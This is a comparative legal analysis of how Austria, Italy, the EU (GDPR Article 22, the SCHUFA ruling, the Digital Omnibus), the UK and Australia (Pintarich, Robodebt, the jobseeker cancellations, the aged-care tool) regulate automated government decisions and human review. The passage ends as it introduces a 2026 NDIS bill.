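A machine-learning system derives its patterns from training data, and often nobody can predict or fully explain a particular result. Factors that the law does not allow may influence the outcome without anyone noticing. One approval does not show that the authority wanted each result, so the government expects further evidence of control:

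- The authority must understand the system well enough to make an informed forecast of its results. This includes knowing what data went into its training.
- A competent authority must test the system and document the tests. It need not be the authority that will use the system, so one Austrian state can rely on another's work.
- The authority must be able to stop the process and hand a case to an official, as far as this is technically possible.
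- Officials must check samples of the decisions while the system is in use.

These duties also apply to rule-based systems, where they are easier to meet. The system generally may not keep changing how it reaches its results. If the law changes, the authority needs a new approval and new tests before it uses the adapted version. It also needs a separate statutory basis to use data from real cases to develop the AI further.

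An informed forecast is a much weaker standard than knowing every result in advance. The government concedes that a stricter standard would make machine learning practically impossible to use. That explains the draft's wording but does not settle whether it is constitutional. The Constitutional Court developed its test for programs that left operators no choice. It could plausibly accept that good testing gives an authority determining influence, or hold that an authority does not determine a result it cannot predict.

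### Which breaches make a decision void

The old sanction still applies to the most basic errors. A decision that no official has approved has no legal effect if no regulation or statute allows the matter to be automated. The same is true if the authority's electronic signature is missing.

Failures of testing, control or publication only make a decision unlawful, so it becomes final unless the recipient objects in time. An objection removes the decision whatever the reason, which is convenient for the recipient. But under the March design, which the June bill largely keeps, the recipient can go to court only after an official has issued a new decision, and by then the automated one no longer exists. Courts may therefore seldom examine whether an authority tested its system properly, and the decisions that other people received from the same system remain in force.

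The authority's own power to correct decisions therefore matters more. If sampling reveals a fault, the authority can cancel or change all the affected decisions within two months, with as much regard as possible for rights people have already acquired. It can correct a decision in the recipient's favour at any time. But both powers depend on the authority looking for the fault, and the bill does not specify how often it should check.

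### From consultation to the final vote

Critics raised several of these points during the consultation in spring 2026. Klagsverband (2026), an anti-discrimination association, asked for checks at fixed intervals and for ongoing statistical tests of whether a system disadvantages particular groups. The June bill requires measures against discrimination, but how often and how closely officials check would depend on the subject.

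ÖRAK, the Austrian bar, argued that a human must bear final responsibility, but the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority". The June notes still attribute decisions to the authority's will. No official is responsible for the individual decision, though one may have approved the system.

epicenter.works, a digital-rights organisation, wanted to limit full automation to narrow exceptions and otherwise use AI only to support officials. In epicenter.works's later open letter, it accepted automation for clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow fixed rules, and objected mainly that the bill did not treat large language models differently enough. The Economic Chamber supported the plan. WKÖ (2026) expected it to speed up simple, standardised mass procedures above all. The two organisations are not far apart on which cases to automate. They differ on whether the law itself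 should confine automation to those cases, and the bill does not.

The opposition asked for improvements to the bill but did not reject it in principle when it passed the constitutional committee on 16 September, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). The far-right Freedom Party was harsher in the plenary debate a week later, when its speaker called the bill too vague, too broad and possibly unconstitutional (FPÖ, 2026).

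The National Council, the lower house, passed the bill on 23 September with the votes of the three governing parties (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples of what authorities might automate. The same law creates a general framework for granting benefits without an application, so a family could receive a decision that it didn't request and that no official made. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) mentions family allowance as a model for this framework.

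The Federal Council, the upper house, approved the law on 8 October (APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026)). It takes effect at the end of the day the government publishes it, but publication is not yet confirmed. Section 18(3) will still apply to a matter unless a regulation or statute has opened it to automation.

### Italy keeps a person responsible for each decision

Italian law is close to what the Austrian bar asked for. Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025 leaves a person solely responsible for a decision that AI supports. Ferrari Zumbini reports that the authority must also make the system's operation understandable and its use traceable. Approving an AI system once and then letting it issue decisions would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

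The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had already moved in this direction in 2019, in disputes over a program that assigned teachers to posts. Its ruling no. 8472 held that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision, and that the process must include a person who can check, confirm or contradict the automated result. The court did not limit algorithms to bound decisions, which leave the official no discretion, so Italy, like Austria and unlike Germany, does not base its rule on whether a decision involves discretion.

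Ferrari Zumbini notes that Italian courts also treat the algorithm as an administrative act or document, so the people affected can demand information about how it works. Unlike Austria's objection, this lets them challenge a fault in the program as well as the result in their own case.

Article 14 concerns AI, so it may not cover conventional programs that apply fixed rules, although these issue many routine decisions. For such programs, the Council of State's principle is the more important safeguard. But a human contribution "capable of" correcting a result need not involve examining every case, so an authority could argue that it is enough to have an official available to step in.

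## Judging how much human involvement is enough: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An official who is merely available to step in would not satisfy this requirement. The article applies to both public bodies and private companies in every member state, without the need for national legislation.

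The test under Article 22 is how much a person contributed to the decision, which is harder to establish than whether someone signed it. The article does not require a signature.

### A decision, solely automated, with serious effects

Article 22 has its own concept of a decision, so it can cover an act that national law would not treat as an administrative decision. But it protects only individuals, so it normally does not apply when a program refuses a permit to a company.

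Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and "solely" is the word that matters most in practice. If a person contributes enough to a decision, the article no longer applies, which gives agencies a reason to involve someone. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities warned against token involvement. They said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In effect, the guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful. However, they do not bind the courts, and they set no minimum time for looking at a file.

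In the earlier example, an official refused a kiosk licence after an AI program gave a negative opinion. Under the guidelines, Article 22 does not apply if she read the file and could have granted the licence, but it probably does if she only put her name under the program's opinion.

The legal or similarly significant effect that Article 22 requires is usually easy to establish in government work, since stopping a housing benefit or refusing citizenship changes someone's legal position. The effect of selecting someone for a tax audit or a home visit is less clear. Selection may take up the person's time and worry them without changing any of their rights, and whether that is "similarly significant" will depend on how intrusive the inspection is.

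The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. It applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the phrase "the right not to be subject" could suggest that people must object first. Each termination that an agency unlawfully automates is therefore a breach, even if nobody complains.

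### Three exceptions, one of which a government can write for itself

| Exception | Who can lift the prohibition | Safeguards in the text of Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | Nobody in particular; the contract must make it necessary | At least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | The lawmaker | "Suitable measures", which the authorising law must contain |
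| The person explicitly consents | The person affected | The same as for a contract |

Public authorities can seldom use the contract or consent exceptions. A benefit claimant has no contract with the benefits office. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there often is with a public authority, and a claimant who needs help with rent is hardly free to refuse.

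That leaves the second exception, under which a government can use legislation to authorise its own automated decisions. For example, it can ask parliament for a statute that lets a computer end benefits. Germany's Section 35a, together with the specific provisions it calls for, is a national law of this kind. A ministerial regulation may also be enough, because according to the preamble a legal basis does not have to be an act of parliament unless the national constitution requires one. Austria's new law goes further by letting the authority that makes the decisions issue the regulation itself in some cases.

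EU law limits what such a law may contain. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards for the other two exceptions but not for this one. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice used the preamble to fill this gap. Suitable measures must include at least the right to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision. They must also include sound statistical methods and precautions against errors and discrimination. The authorising law must also respect the GDPR's general principles. Where the GDPR requires someone to weigh competing interests in the individual case, a national law cannot fix the result for every case in advance.

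A government can therefore make a decision without involving a person beforehand, but a person must still review it afterwards if asked. For most public authorities, Article 22 in effect requires a legal basis and this review. In the earlier example of 10,000 monthly terminations, officials could still leave 9,700 files unopened.

A fully automated decision that uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, must also have either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. This condition applies to decisions on nearly every disability benefit. But the lawmaker who authorises the automation can usually enact the public-interest law as well.

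Whether a decision that breaches Article 22 is void depends on national law, because the article has no rule on this. People can complain to a data-protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The authority can prohibit the processing. Each member state decides whether its data-protection authorities may fine public bodies.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments, had given the lender a score for OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete some entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as business secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ sued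 in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, lenders refused credit in almost every case where the score was too low. If SCHUFA had been right that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have had to explain how SCHUFA calculated the score, because the lender did not know. The case then returned to Wiesbaden, where, according to the law firm Michalsons, the judges had to determine whether a German provision on credit scoring was a valid authorising law.

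The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, but nothing in Article 22 limits its reasoning to them. A central data unit might send fraud scores to municipal benefits offices, which then suspend benefits for nearly everyone with a high score. German administrative law would treat the score as only a preparation for the decision. Under SCHUFA, the data unit may be making the decisions itself, in which case it would need an exception under Article 22 even though a caseworker signs every suspension.

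This test is less certain than asking whether a person took part. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, questions whether a credit score is really a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The Court did not say how much reliance is "strong", and the body that produces the score may not know how much others rely on it. If one municipality follows the score in 95% of cases and its neighbour in 60%, the same score could be a decision in the first and not in the second. A new manager could also change the result, even if the software stayed the same.

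A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because a caseworker who agrees with 95% of a computer's scores may be deferring to it, or may have examined every file and found that the scores were usually right. To tell which, a court would need evidence of how the caseworker worked, such as the time spent, the documents opened and the reasons given for disagreeing with the other 5%.

Still, the more certain test would be much easier to evade. An agency could satisfy it by having an official click to approve each decision, while the score still determined the outcome. The SCHUFA test makes planning harder for agencies, but it depends on what actually determined the result. A drafter who wants a rule that is both predictable and hard to evade could keep the SCHUFA test and require agencies to record how often officials depart from a score, which would at least give courts evidence to examine.

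### What the person can find out

The GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it.

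The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not. For example, it would be useful to tell the man whose housing benefit stopped because of a namesake's payroll record that the benefit would have continued without the income from a particular employer, because he would immediately see that he had never worked there.

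A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. National law cannot impose a general rule against access.

This right applies only if there is an automated decision. An agency that adds enough human involvement to escape Article 22 therefore also escapes this duty to explain the program, although national law may still oblige it to give reasons. Someone who suspects automation may also be unable to prove it. In a case before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a company asked whether the information must concern a specific automated decision or whether it is enough that one may have been made at some point. If a specific decision is required, people would have to identify it before they could request the information that would reveal it.

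### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

The longest test of Article 22 against a public body concerned a system that never went into regular use. Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) wanted to estimate job seekers' prospects from their personal data. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the program grouped people by whether their chances were high, medium or low, and the group affected which support measures they could get. Advisers would see the result and make the final assessment.

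The data-protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide start. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. Three years later, shortly after SCHUFA, the higher Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It was no longer enough that an adviser formally had the last word, so the lower court had to establish how much the calculated chances influenced the advisers.

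In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the employment service. According to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court found no breach of the GDPR and concluded that the advisers kept full authority over the decision. It based this conclusion on findings that advisers had thorough training in assessing a person's prospects independently, had express permission to correct the program's value if they disagreed, and always interviewed the job seeker before making the assessment.

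These findings suggest that a public body should provide training, permission to depart from the score, and an interview. The interview seems the most important because it supplies information that the program does not have. An adviser who has only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing with the score. But these measures show only that advisers could depart from the score, not that they would under time pressure. Experiments on human reviewers give reason for caution on that point.

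The employment service won too late to save the system. It had already had to delete all the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project is definitively dead. Unlike a rule that only the affected person can enforce, Article 22 let a regulator stop the whole system without waiting for a job seeker to discover the automation and sue. In the court's view the regulator was wrong in law, but five years of litigation could not undo the effect of its intervention. A government that dislikes this power can pass an authorising law before it builds the system.

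### Police decisions and passenger data

When the police process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Member states have to write the directive's rules into national law. Article 11 of the directive requires them to prohibit fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision.

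A suspect cannot waive this protection by consenting, and there is no exception for contracts. The directive also expressly requires the authorising law to provide at least a right to human intervention, which the Court had to read into the corresponding part of the GDPR. But the only exception left is authorisation by law, which the state controls. Like Section 35a, Article 11 does not usually cover an officer who stops a car because of a computer alert.

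EU law is stricter about air passenger data. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which compares the data with police databases and preset criteria. A member of the unit's staff must review each match by non-automated means before the unit passes it on. The authorities that receive it may not make a decision that harms the passenger solely because of the automated processing.

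The Court of Justice examined this system in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in June 2022. According to the figures before the Court, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six of the computer's matches were wrong. A reviewer who confirmed every match would have sent all the wrongly flagged passengers on to the police.

The Court upheld the directive but read strict conditions into it:

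- The state must give reviewers clear and precise rules with objective criteria, so that they treat similar matches alike and do not discriminate.
- The unit must not pass on a match if the review produces no reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- Staff must document the review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The system may not use machine learning that changes its own criteria, or their weights, without human intervention. The Court reasoned that nobody could properly review a match without being able to understand why the program had produced it.

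The last condition is stricter than Austria's 2026 law, which accepts an informed forecast of what a machine-learning system will do. A reviewer looking at one passenger has to understand that passenger's result, and a good forecast about thousands of results does not help with that. The passenger rules come closer than Article 22 to specifying what a human reviewer has to do, and they require the review even if the passenger does not ask for it.

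### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The new wording would have dropped the right not to be subject to certain decisions. Instead, it would have allowed a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to "be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applied.

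EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. The logical difference is small, because a rule that allows automation only in three cases forbids it in all others. But the wording could still matter in court. Judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a person who can invoke a right is in a better position than one who must show that a company or agency failed to meet a condition.

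The Commission also wanted to widen the contract exception, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it just as well. This would matter less for decisions about benefits and fines than for decisions by public bodies that deal with people by contract, such as a municipal housing company choosing its tenants.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, did not accept the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the first compromise text appeared to have dropped it. An explanatory note from April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that the second compromise keeps the prohibition and still frames it as a right, as several governments had demanded. The second compromise moves the easier test for contracts into the preamble, where it would guide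 interpretation. The third text, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) from May, again gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions.

A less noticed part of the package could make explanations harder to obtain. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request for access to data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. A claimant who wants to know why a computer ended her benefit so that she can appeal might well have such a purpose. The May text instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, but its examples of abuse include requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" or to burden public authorities. An agency facing a lawsuit over its software could try to use these examples to refuse requests from the people who most need the information.

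The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the German objections he describes were about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Whether the agreed position keeps the May wording of Article 22 is unconfirmed.

Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has adopted its own position. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the political camps still far apart in early October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position. The original Article 22 therefore remains in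 force in December 2026, and a change before mid-2027 looks unlikely.

The package's changes to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, moved faster. Parliament approved them in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and Cornelißen reports that the postponed deadlines have applied since July. The act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard a result or stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover many systems for public benefits, policing, migration and asylum. They were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products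 such as lifts. The act does not by itself require a human to make each decision.

### The United Kingdom reverses the starting point

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with four new articles. An organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone in most cases, if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. As safeguards, it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act still prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, when they rely on sensitive data.

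After the change, a British council that wants to automate parking permits can usually rely on its general power to run the permit scheme, so lawmakers no longer have to consider whether a computer should decide. A council in the EU would need a law that authorises the automated decision. A program that decides disability benefits in Britain would still need a firmer legal basis, because it uses health data.

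The police may also withhold the safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect would obstruct an investigation. If they do, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Unlike under the ordinary British rule, this review happens without a request, but the suspect may not know about it.

The British act improves on the EU text in one respect. It states that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. In EU law, the first point comes from guidelines and the second from the SCHUFA judgment. But the act also lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A government could use this power to set a demanding standard, such as an interview, or to declare that a brief check of a list is enough.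 Decisions made after such a check would then not count as solely automated, so the safeguards would not apply.

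## Finding out whether anyone decided: Australia before and after Robodebt

Australia has no general rule, like the one Austria had, that an official must approve each decision, and no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. Its courts have instead asked whether there was a decision, which they have usually taken to require that somebody made up their mind. A 2018 tax case tested whether a letter sent by a computer counts as a decision when nobody has made up their mind.

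### The letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, spoke to both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. A computer produced the letter, and Celantano did not read it before it went out.

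In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it described as including an estimate of the interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had issued the letter in error. After two refusals, it cancelled a very small part of the interest in May 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already settled the matter and that the office had no power to decide it again.

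The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that only a more senior officer could cancel more than $75,000, and had meant to leave the question open. The letter therefore recorded a decision to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay, but no decision about the interest.

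The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and that people might be less able to rely on official letters. They thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often", and said an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a conclusion.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the majority had taken their test from the wrong kind of case. The test came from a 1999 judgment about a refugee tribunal member who had signed a ruling shortly before new submissions arrived. The court had to decide whether it was too late for him to reconsider. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the judge in that case had no reason to consider an official act that involved no thought.

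Kerr also pointed out that people can make decisions without turning their minds to them. Two organisers had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach in Broome, Western Australia, on the same day. Another court held that when the council granted one permit, it also refused the other.

Kerr would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the act as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, was handling the request as part of his job, and meant to send a letter. Kerr saw this as no different from dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake and signing it unread. If officials could disown such letters by describing their private thoughts, nobody, including the bank, could safely act on one. Kerr doubted the problem would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work,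 and thought the law had to recognise decisions made without any human thought.

This approach would not necessarily have bound the office to every misprint. Australian law sometimes lets an authority treat a seriously flawed decision as void and make it again. The office insisted that the letter was not a decision at all, rather than arguing that it was a flawed one.

The majority's test makes a decision depend on human thought, but the agency has the best evidence of what its officer was thinking, and here it relied on the absence of thought to avoid being bound by its own letter. Kerr's test protects people who rely on a letter, but it would also treat a letter cutting someone's benefit as a decision even if no official had read it. Austria's approval rule is easier to apply because a court can look for a recorded act instead of reconstructing a state of mind. A drafter could also allow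 only the person affected to argue that no human made a decision. Under that rule, Pintarich would have kept the benefit of the letter.

### Statutes that put an official's name to a program's output

Under the majority's test, a notice that a computer issues with no official involved is probably not a decision unless a statute makes it one. Many Australian statutes do this with an attribution clause, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official.

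Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act is typical. It lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to be used under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. A decision made by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Section 495A of the Migration Act similarly lets the immigration minister use programs to make decisions, exercise powers and comply with obligations, as LSJ, a journal for lawyers, explains. The Act then treats the program's decisions as the minister's.

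Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found clauses of this kind in 35 federal statutes. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 provisions that authorise automated decisions. Jobberns and Guihot report that most of the clauses they found passed with little or no debate, often as a small part of a long bill. Section 6A dates from 2001 and was part of a bill about recovering debts. The government said at the time that a program would automatically deduct what people owed from their benefits.

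The clauses usually do not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a body that advised the government, recommended that computers make final decisions only where there was no discretion. Section 6A contains no such limit. It also lets the Secretary choose what to automate without a regulation or further vote. Austria's new law at least requires a regulation and a published list.

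An attribution clause does help the person affected in one way, by making the output count as a decision that they can appeal and that an official must answer for. An agency would also find it harder to argue, as the tax office did, that nobody had decided anything. But the clause might not have helped Pintarich, because the program in his case only filled in a letter and did not assess whether to cancel the interest.

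The United Kingdom reached a similar result with different wording. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer acting for the minister may make a benefit decision, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Parliament has added new benefits to the list as it created them. If a contractor is allowed to make the decision, a computer for which the contractor is responsible may make it too.

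| Provision | What the computer may do | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6A, Australian social security | Make any decision the Secretary may make under social security law | The Secretary, who is taken to have decided |
| Section 495A, Australian migration | Make decisions, exercise powers and comply with obligations for the minister | The minister, who is taken to have decided |
| Section 2, UK social security | Make decisions and assessments and issue certificates under listed statutes | An officer or contractor, who is responsible for operating the computer |

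The British wording states openly that the computer decides, and it makes a person responsible for running the computer. The Australian wording instead attributes to the Secretary thousands of decisions that the Secretary has never seen. Neither requires anyone to look at a case before the decision takes effect.

### What Robodebt calculated, and what it left out

Section 6A was already in force when the government introduced Robodebt, the scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. The program spread the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

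Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months in which she earned nothing. Her income averaged $1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The program would count $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she claimed, although she had declared her income correctly.

Before the scheme, compliance officers looked into such mismatches and could ask an employer for payroll records. Robodebt largely removed this step. It sent people a notice and left them to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

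Robodebt wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), an article on the website of independent member of parliament Kate Chaney. Former Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher put the number at half a million and the cost of redress at about $2 billion in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS (2026)).

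The scheme's fault was to treat an average as showing what someone earned in a particular fortnight. An official who approved the same figure without checking it would have made the same error, so a signature on each debt would not have made the scheme lawful. An attribution clause does not replace the missing inquiry into the facts either.

### Two recommendations and a framework that has not arrived

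In July 2023 the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider legislation to set consistent rules for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). It said that people should have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, that agencies should explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias (recommendation 17.2).

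Neither recommendation would require a person to make or approve a decision. The commission relied on openness, review and audit, although it had blamed much of the harm on the loss of the human element.

The government accepted both recommendations in 2023. Its commitments were modest because the recommendations only asked it to "consider" reform. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it undertook to consider opportunities for a consistent legal framework and, once that work had progressed, to consider an auditing body. Existing attribution clauses would continue to operate in the meantime.

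The department consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It spoke to 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions, as it recorded in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In August 2025 it published a summary and promised to use the responses when implementing recommendation 17.1.

In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework for automated decisions, as one of five priorities for AI safety (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Her department had already said in November 2024 that it was leading this work. The announcement came three years after the Royal Commission reported, and no bill accompanied it.

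People have trouble finding out where agencies use automation. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, iTnews reports. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and none published a policy on how they used them.

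### When "must" became "may": the jobseeker cancellations

While the government was considering a framework, a program was cancelling unemployment payments in breach of a law that Parliament had changed in 2022.

Many jobseekers must apply for jobs, attend appointments and carry out other tasks to keep their payments. Repeated failures lead to penalties, the heaviest of which is cancellation. Someone whose payment is cancelled has to apply again and loses at least four weeks of income. Before the final penalties, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

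Until April 2022, the law provided that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. The computer system applied this rule by cancelling the payment automatically once an officer recorded that there was no excuse.

Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". The decision-maker now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For example, if a man missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon, an officer could reasonably decide not to cancel his payment. But the software still cancelled payments as soon as an officer rejected an excuse, and the officers did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

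The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that these cancellations were contrary to law. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, when the employment department paused them. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the pause, under a related provision that the department had not yet suspended.

An officer had taken part in all 964 cases, which might have satisfied a rule that required only human involvement. The officer had the facts and exercised real judgement about the excuse, but did not answer the second question, whether to cancel. The attribution clause, Section 6A, did not help the department either. It can treat a cancellation as the Secretary's decision, but it could not show that anyone had weighed whether to cancel. In Germany, the same one-word amendment would have turned a bound decision into a discretionary one and taken it outside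 Section 35a.

The mistake began in the drafting, when the department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automated system worked and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The department told the Ombudsman that it had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it planned no changes to its processes. But it had asked for a broad discretion, and Parliament had enacted one. The Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating any discretion, because Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion.

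The 2022 law also required the head of the department to set out a framework protecting people who used digital employment services, covering natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. Staff drafted one, but after the Robodebt report the department postponed it to keep it consistent with the government-wide rules recommended to prevent another Robodebt. The framework was still not in place by August 2025.

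The department accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). By 1 December 2025 it had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found the method of compensation unfair because people had to find old records to claim for further losses, even though the department had made the error. It counted 985 unlawful cancellations among the 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average 16% of the people using the employment service.

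(New South Wales had its own dispute over automation and discretion, after the state automated the seizure of debtors' wages and bank balances.)

### The aged-care score that assessors could not change

Officers in the jobseeker system did not use the discretion they had, while aged care assessors reportedly wanted to change results but could not.

Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has assigned older Australians a funding level for care at home, using information that a human assessor collects. iTnews reports that many people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and received a lower level of support, and that assessors could not override the result. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry examined the tool. The Commonwealth Ombudsman confirmed in April 2026 that it was investigating complaints.

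The requests do not show how often the tool was wrong, since not everyone with a wrong result asks for a review. But the design is a problem even if most scores are right. The assessor has met the person and may have noticed, for example, that a woman who can climb her stairs is terrified of doing so, but the assessor can only supply data and has no authority to change the score.

Opposition, Greens and independent senators responded with a bill to make such tools support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it. The Senate passed it, but the House of Representatives had not when iTnews reported on it in July 2026. By September the government had conceded a narrower fix, which Chaney described in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) as applying only to "clearly incorrect" results.

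That is a much smaller power than the senators proposed. An assessor might be able to correct a score that ignores a recent stroke. It is less certain that an assessor could change a score that is only one level too low, which is where professional judgement is most useful.

### Automated discretion in disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2026 the government proposed a large bill to limit the scheme's cost. The bill included a power to automate decisions, and that power goes further than the usual attribution clause.

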